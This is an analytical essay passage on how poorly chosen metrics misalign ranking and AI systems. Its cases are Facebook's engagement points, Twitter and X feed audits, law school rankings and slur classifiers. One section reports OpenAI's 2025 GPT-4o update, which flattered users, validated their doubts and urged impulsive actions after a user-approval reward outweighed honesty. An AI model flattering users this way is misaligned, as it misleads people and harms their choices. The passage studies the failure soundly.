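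Facebook couldn't observe well-being directly, so it used substitutes. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs the process from public statements. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people what content they had found most meaningful and designed its systems to match their answers. The company used such surveys to train a program to predict meaningful interactions. It didn't ask users whether this was the right thing to measure, and it published no evaluation of whether their well-being improved.

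Facebook staff measured success in points. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes company documents in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. These points were then multiplied by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. An angry face was worth five likes, the same as any other emoji reaction (Nieman Lab, 2021). Before multipliers, a photograph with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a post with 20 likes and 30 long, furious comments would earn 920.

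The change worked by some measures. People spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. This mattered to the company because engagement had declined throughout 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Company researchers also found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts.

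Publishers and politicians changed what they posted. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The head of BuzzFeed complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, which gave him a commercial reason to complain, and the Polish party may have been glad to blame Facebook for its own tactics. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports data from a tracking company showing more articles on divisive topics, but there was no unchanged version of Facebook for comparison. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

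Facebook's own tests are better evidence. Its ranking favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. When staff reduced this effect for posts about health and civic matters, less false content spread. In an April 2020 memo, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced the interaction score.

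This failure came mostly from a poor measure, since users' survey answers showed the problem within months. Facebook's way of combining people's reactions probably made it worse. One person who writes ten furious comments adds 300 points to a post, and the score doesn't drop if nine others silently wish the argument would stop.

Nothing in the documents suggests that Facebook had to look beyond people's preferences to see what had gone wrong. It wanted to strengthen bonds between friends. Although friendship is one of Charles Taylor's irreducibly social goods, friends can usually say whether a conversation brought them closer, and Facebook already had a panel it could ask.

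### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want to see the posts they engage with. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X). For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting, or lingering for at least two minutes. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

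Milli and colleagues compared the algorithm's choices with recent tweets, which helps to rule out the possibility that a feed is angry simply because its owner follows angry people. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the recent tweets varied. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political sides, by 0.24. Reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

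People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in a chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted overall, but a bad one for political tweets.

The researchers then built a third feed from people's answers. They gave each of a user's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and readers didn't feel significantly different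 about the two sides after reading one feed rather than the other.

With only three possible answers, many tweets tie. If a reader says yes to fourteen tweets, four of them must be left out. Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random, then in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to a political group. The second method greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. By their own answers, readers lost nothing, because the rule chose only between tweets they had rated equally. But the researchers decided that civility should break the ties.

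The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Readers had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so they may have had few civil tweets from opponents to say yes to. The effects on people's feelings may not last. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months, the platforms' ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

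People disliked the political tweets the algorithm selected, again because it optimized for a poor measure. The attacks that remained in the third feed are a problem of aggregation, since each reader chose only for herself and the people under attack had no say. Someone who builds objectives from preferences could also count the wishes of the people attacked, but would have to ask people about more than their own feeds.

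### Replies and frequent posters

More recent research suggests which signals cause the problem. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts available to their feeds. The study covered 19 basic values, including caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the posts. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

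Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between people's values and the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

Replies may explain this. People in both parties liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions in the study, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If we count each reply as 27 and every other action as 1, replies make up about two thirds of the total. A user who keeps arguing with posts she finds objectionable could therefore be shown more of them and argue with those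 too. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on actions came from only 149 people.

People may want to read posts that express values they reject. A voter who cares little for tradition, for example, might want to know what traditionalists are saying. So although the study shows that the feed departs from people's values, it doesn't show that the feed departs from what they want to read.

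Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on how feeds combine the activity of many users. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive discussion more likely. Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, this feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. We would expect this if ordinary feeds give a few extreme users too much influence. But the feed made all three changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from giving frequent posters less weight.

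### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

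Adding a useful signal such as user approval to a reward can favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if engineers weight the two equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. The same happens whenever approval has more than a third of the weight.

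OpenAI's test results before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try each new model by hand, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users, and later called this the wrong decision. It had no release test for sycophancy, although it had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

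OpenAI gives no figures showing how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But a poor measure of preferences is enough to explain the failure. A user may enjoy hearing that her plan to quit her job is brilliant but regret it a month later, and a survey then could record that.

The testers' role supports a more modest point, that somebody may have to notice a problem before anyone can measure it. Once people had noticed that the model was too agreeable, OpenAI could add tests for it. The testers also didn't need to belong to any particular community to see the problem.

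### People who adopt the metric as their own

In each of these cases, people's wishes differed from the score, so a survey could reveal the gap. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a problem that a survey might miss. People whose values are subtle or still forming enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, usually as a number. Value capture happens when they adopt the simpler version unchanged and it comes to dominate their decisions.

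One of Nguyen's relatives went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore FitBits, which count the wearer's steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided walking was more important than art or friendship, but their steps were the only part of the holiday that had a clear score.

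A person can use a metric without value capture. She might follow a step target for a few months and drop it if she doesn't feel healthier. If the town paid its fifty players by listening hours, they might add a catchy refrain even though they still thought it spoiled the music. Value capture would happen if they came to judge Tuesday's duet by its listening hours, and they would then say in a survey that they were quite content with the metric.

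Nguyen, who also wrote *The Score* (2026), a book on scoring, explains the appeal of metrics by comparing them with games. A player in a game knows exactly what she is trying to do and how well she has done it. That clarity is a relief ordinary life seldom offers, but someone who cares only about her citation or follower count can have it at work. She can also easily justify herself to others who use the same metric.

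Institutional metrics tend to leave out local meaning because people in many places have to apply them and add them up. In an example Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, people in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all roughly the same living, but only local people could say how big each hide should be. His officials could measure ten acres anywhere, but ten acres might be a good farm in one county and useless in another.

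The hide was a measurement too, and it carried local meaning. The example shows how hard it is for a number to keep that meaning when strangers have to use it. Local meaning can be lost even when people set their own targets. In a slightly fictionalised story from his own university, Nguyen and his colleagues wanted to defend the humanities and agreed to push for 5% more posts and greater racial diversity. He also wanted to push for creative work, but they had no way to track it from year to year. He calls this value swamping, where a group's own values lose detail as more people have to agree on them.

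His best evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, some concentrated on research or corporate law, while others served poor communities nearby. Applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave the mission up. Many applicants came to want whichever school ranked highest.

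Nguyen accepts that the schools may have been responding to incentives without changing their values. Some applicants were also responding to incentives, since employers look at the ranking too, but Espeland and Sauder found that most applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

The law schools are better evidence than Facebook's points or OpenAI's thumbs that a measure can be unable to capture something valuable. Each mission had its own standard of a good school, and no single ranking could apply them all. Measuring more things wouldn't have solved this, because someone would still have had to weigh free legal help for a neighbourhood against jobs at corporate firms. But the magazine could have published a separate ranking for each mission, so the case shows that one scale can't serve groups with different standards, without showing that no scale could serve any of them.

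Nguyen's argument also doesn't depend on value coming from a group's practices. He recommends tailoring our values to our own circumstances because this makes us more likely to flourish, and he treats interest and boredom as evidence of how well our values suit us. A preference theorist could agree, as long as she counts what people would want after trying several ways of living.

### What outsiders can check

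Metrics also let outsiders check what a group says about itself. Jonathan Stray, who wrote the Partnership on AI post in his own name, recommends them for accountability. He argues that companies are already optimising on a large scale, so refusing to measure the effects would hardly be an improvement. In the Twitter audit, for example, researchers outside the company used ratings from 806 people to show what its algorithm promoted.

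The same applies to small groups. Suppose the fifty players say they choose new members purely for how well they complete a phrase, but they admit 8 of 20 applicants from the old part of town and 1 of 20 from a new estate. Those counts give the other residents a reason to ask why. The players may have a good explanation, but they would need to say more than that outsiders don't understand the music.

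Nguyen accepts that precise, shared targets, such as those for carbon emissions and vaccination rates, are sometimes worth the loss of detail. He wants people to hold different values at different scales, and objects when those at the largest scale always take priority. A harder problem is that a figure people use as a check can become a target. If the council funded groups according to their admission rates, the players might admit people just to improve the figure. The council could reduce this pressure by using the count only to start an inquiry, though the players would still know about the count.

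### Reclaimed slurs

Online moderation raises both of these concerns. Platforms use programs called classifiers to sort posts into categories such as harmful and acceptable. Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify because outsiders use them as insults, while members of the insulted group use them among themselves with affection or pride. The friendly meaning exists only because members regularly use the word that way.

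Suppose 1,000 posts contain such a word. Outsiders use it as an insult in 900 of them, and members of the group use it as a greeting in the other 100. A classifier that marks all 1,000 as harmful is 90% accurate but wrong about every greeting. These figures are invented, but they show how a good overall score can hide this kind of mistake.

Comparing error rates for the two groups of speakers would expose the problem, so here a shared measure helps a minority. But the comparison works only if someone who knows the practice labels the test posts. If the labellers mistook every greeting for an insult, the classifier would appear to be 100% accurate for both groups.

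All three causes of failure could be at work here. A classifier that receives only the text must give identical posts the same score, whoever wrote them, so it may need information about the speaker and the conversation. If three people label each post and the majority decides, two outsiders will always outvote one member of the group when they disagree, which is a fault in aggregation. The friendly meaning also depends on the group's practice as much as any value Raz discusses in his lectures.

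Even so, a measure could include that meaning. A platform could ask members of the group to label the posts, much as Wikipedia's editors label edits, and train a program on their answers. The program might learn to tell the greetings from the insults quite reliably. But the labels wouldn't show whether a platform should allow the word, because they would only describe how people use it. Some members of the group may hate hearing the word even from each other, and making the program more accurate wouldn't settle their disagreement with those who enjoy it.
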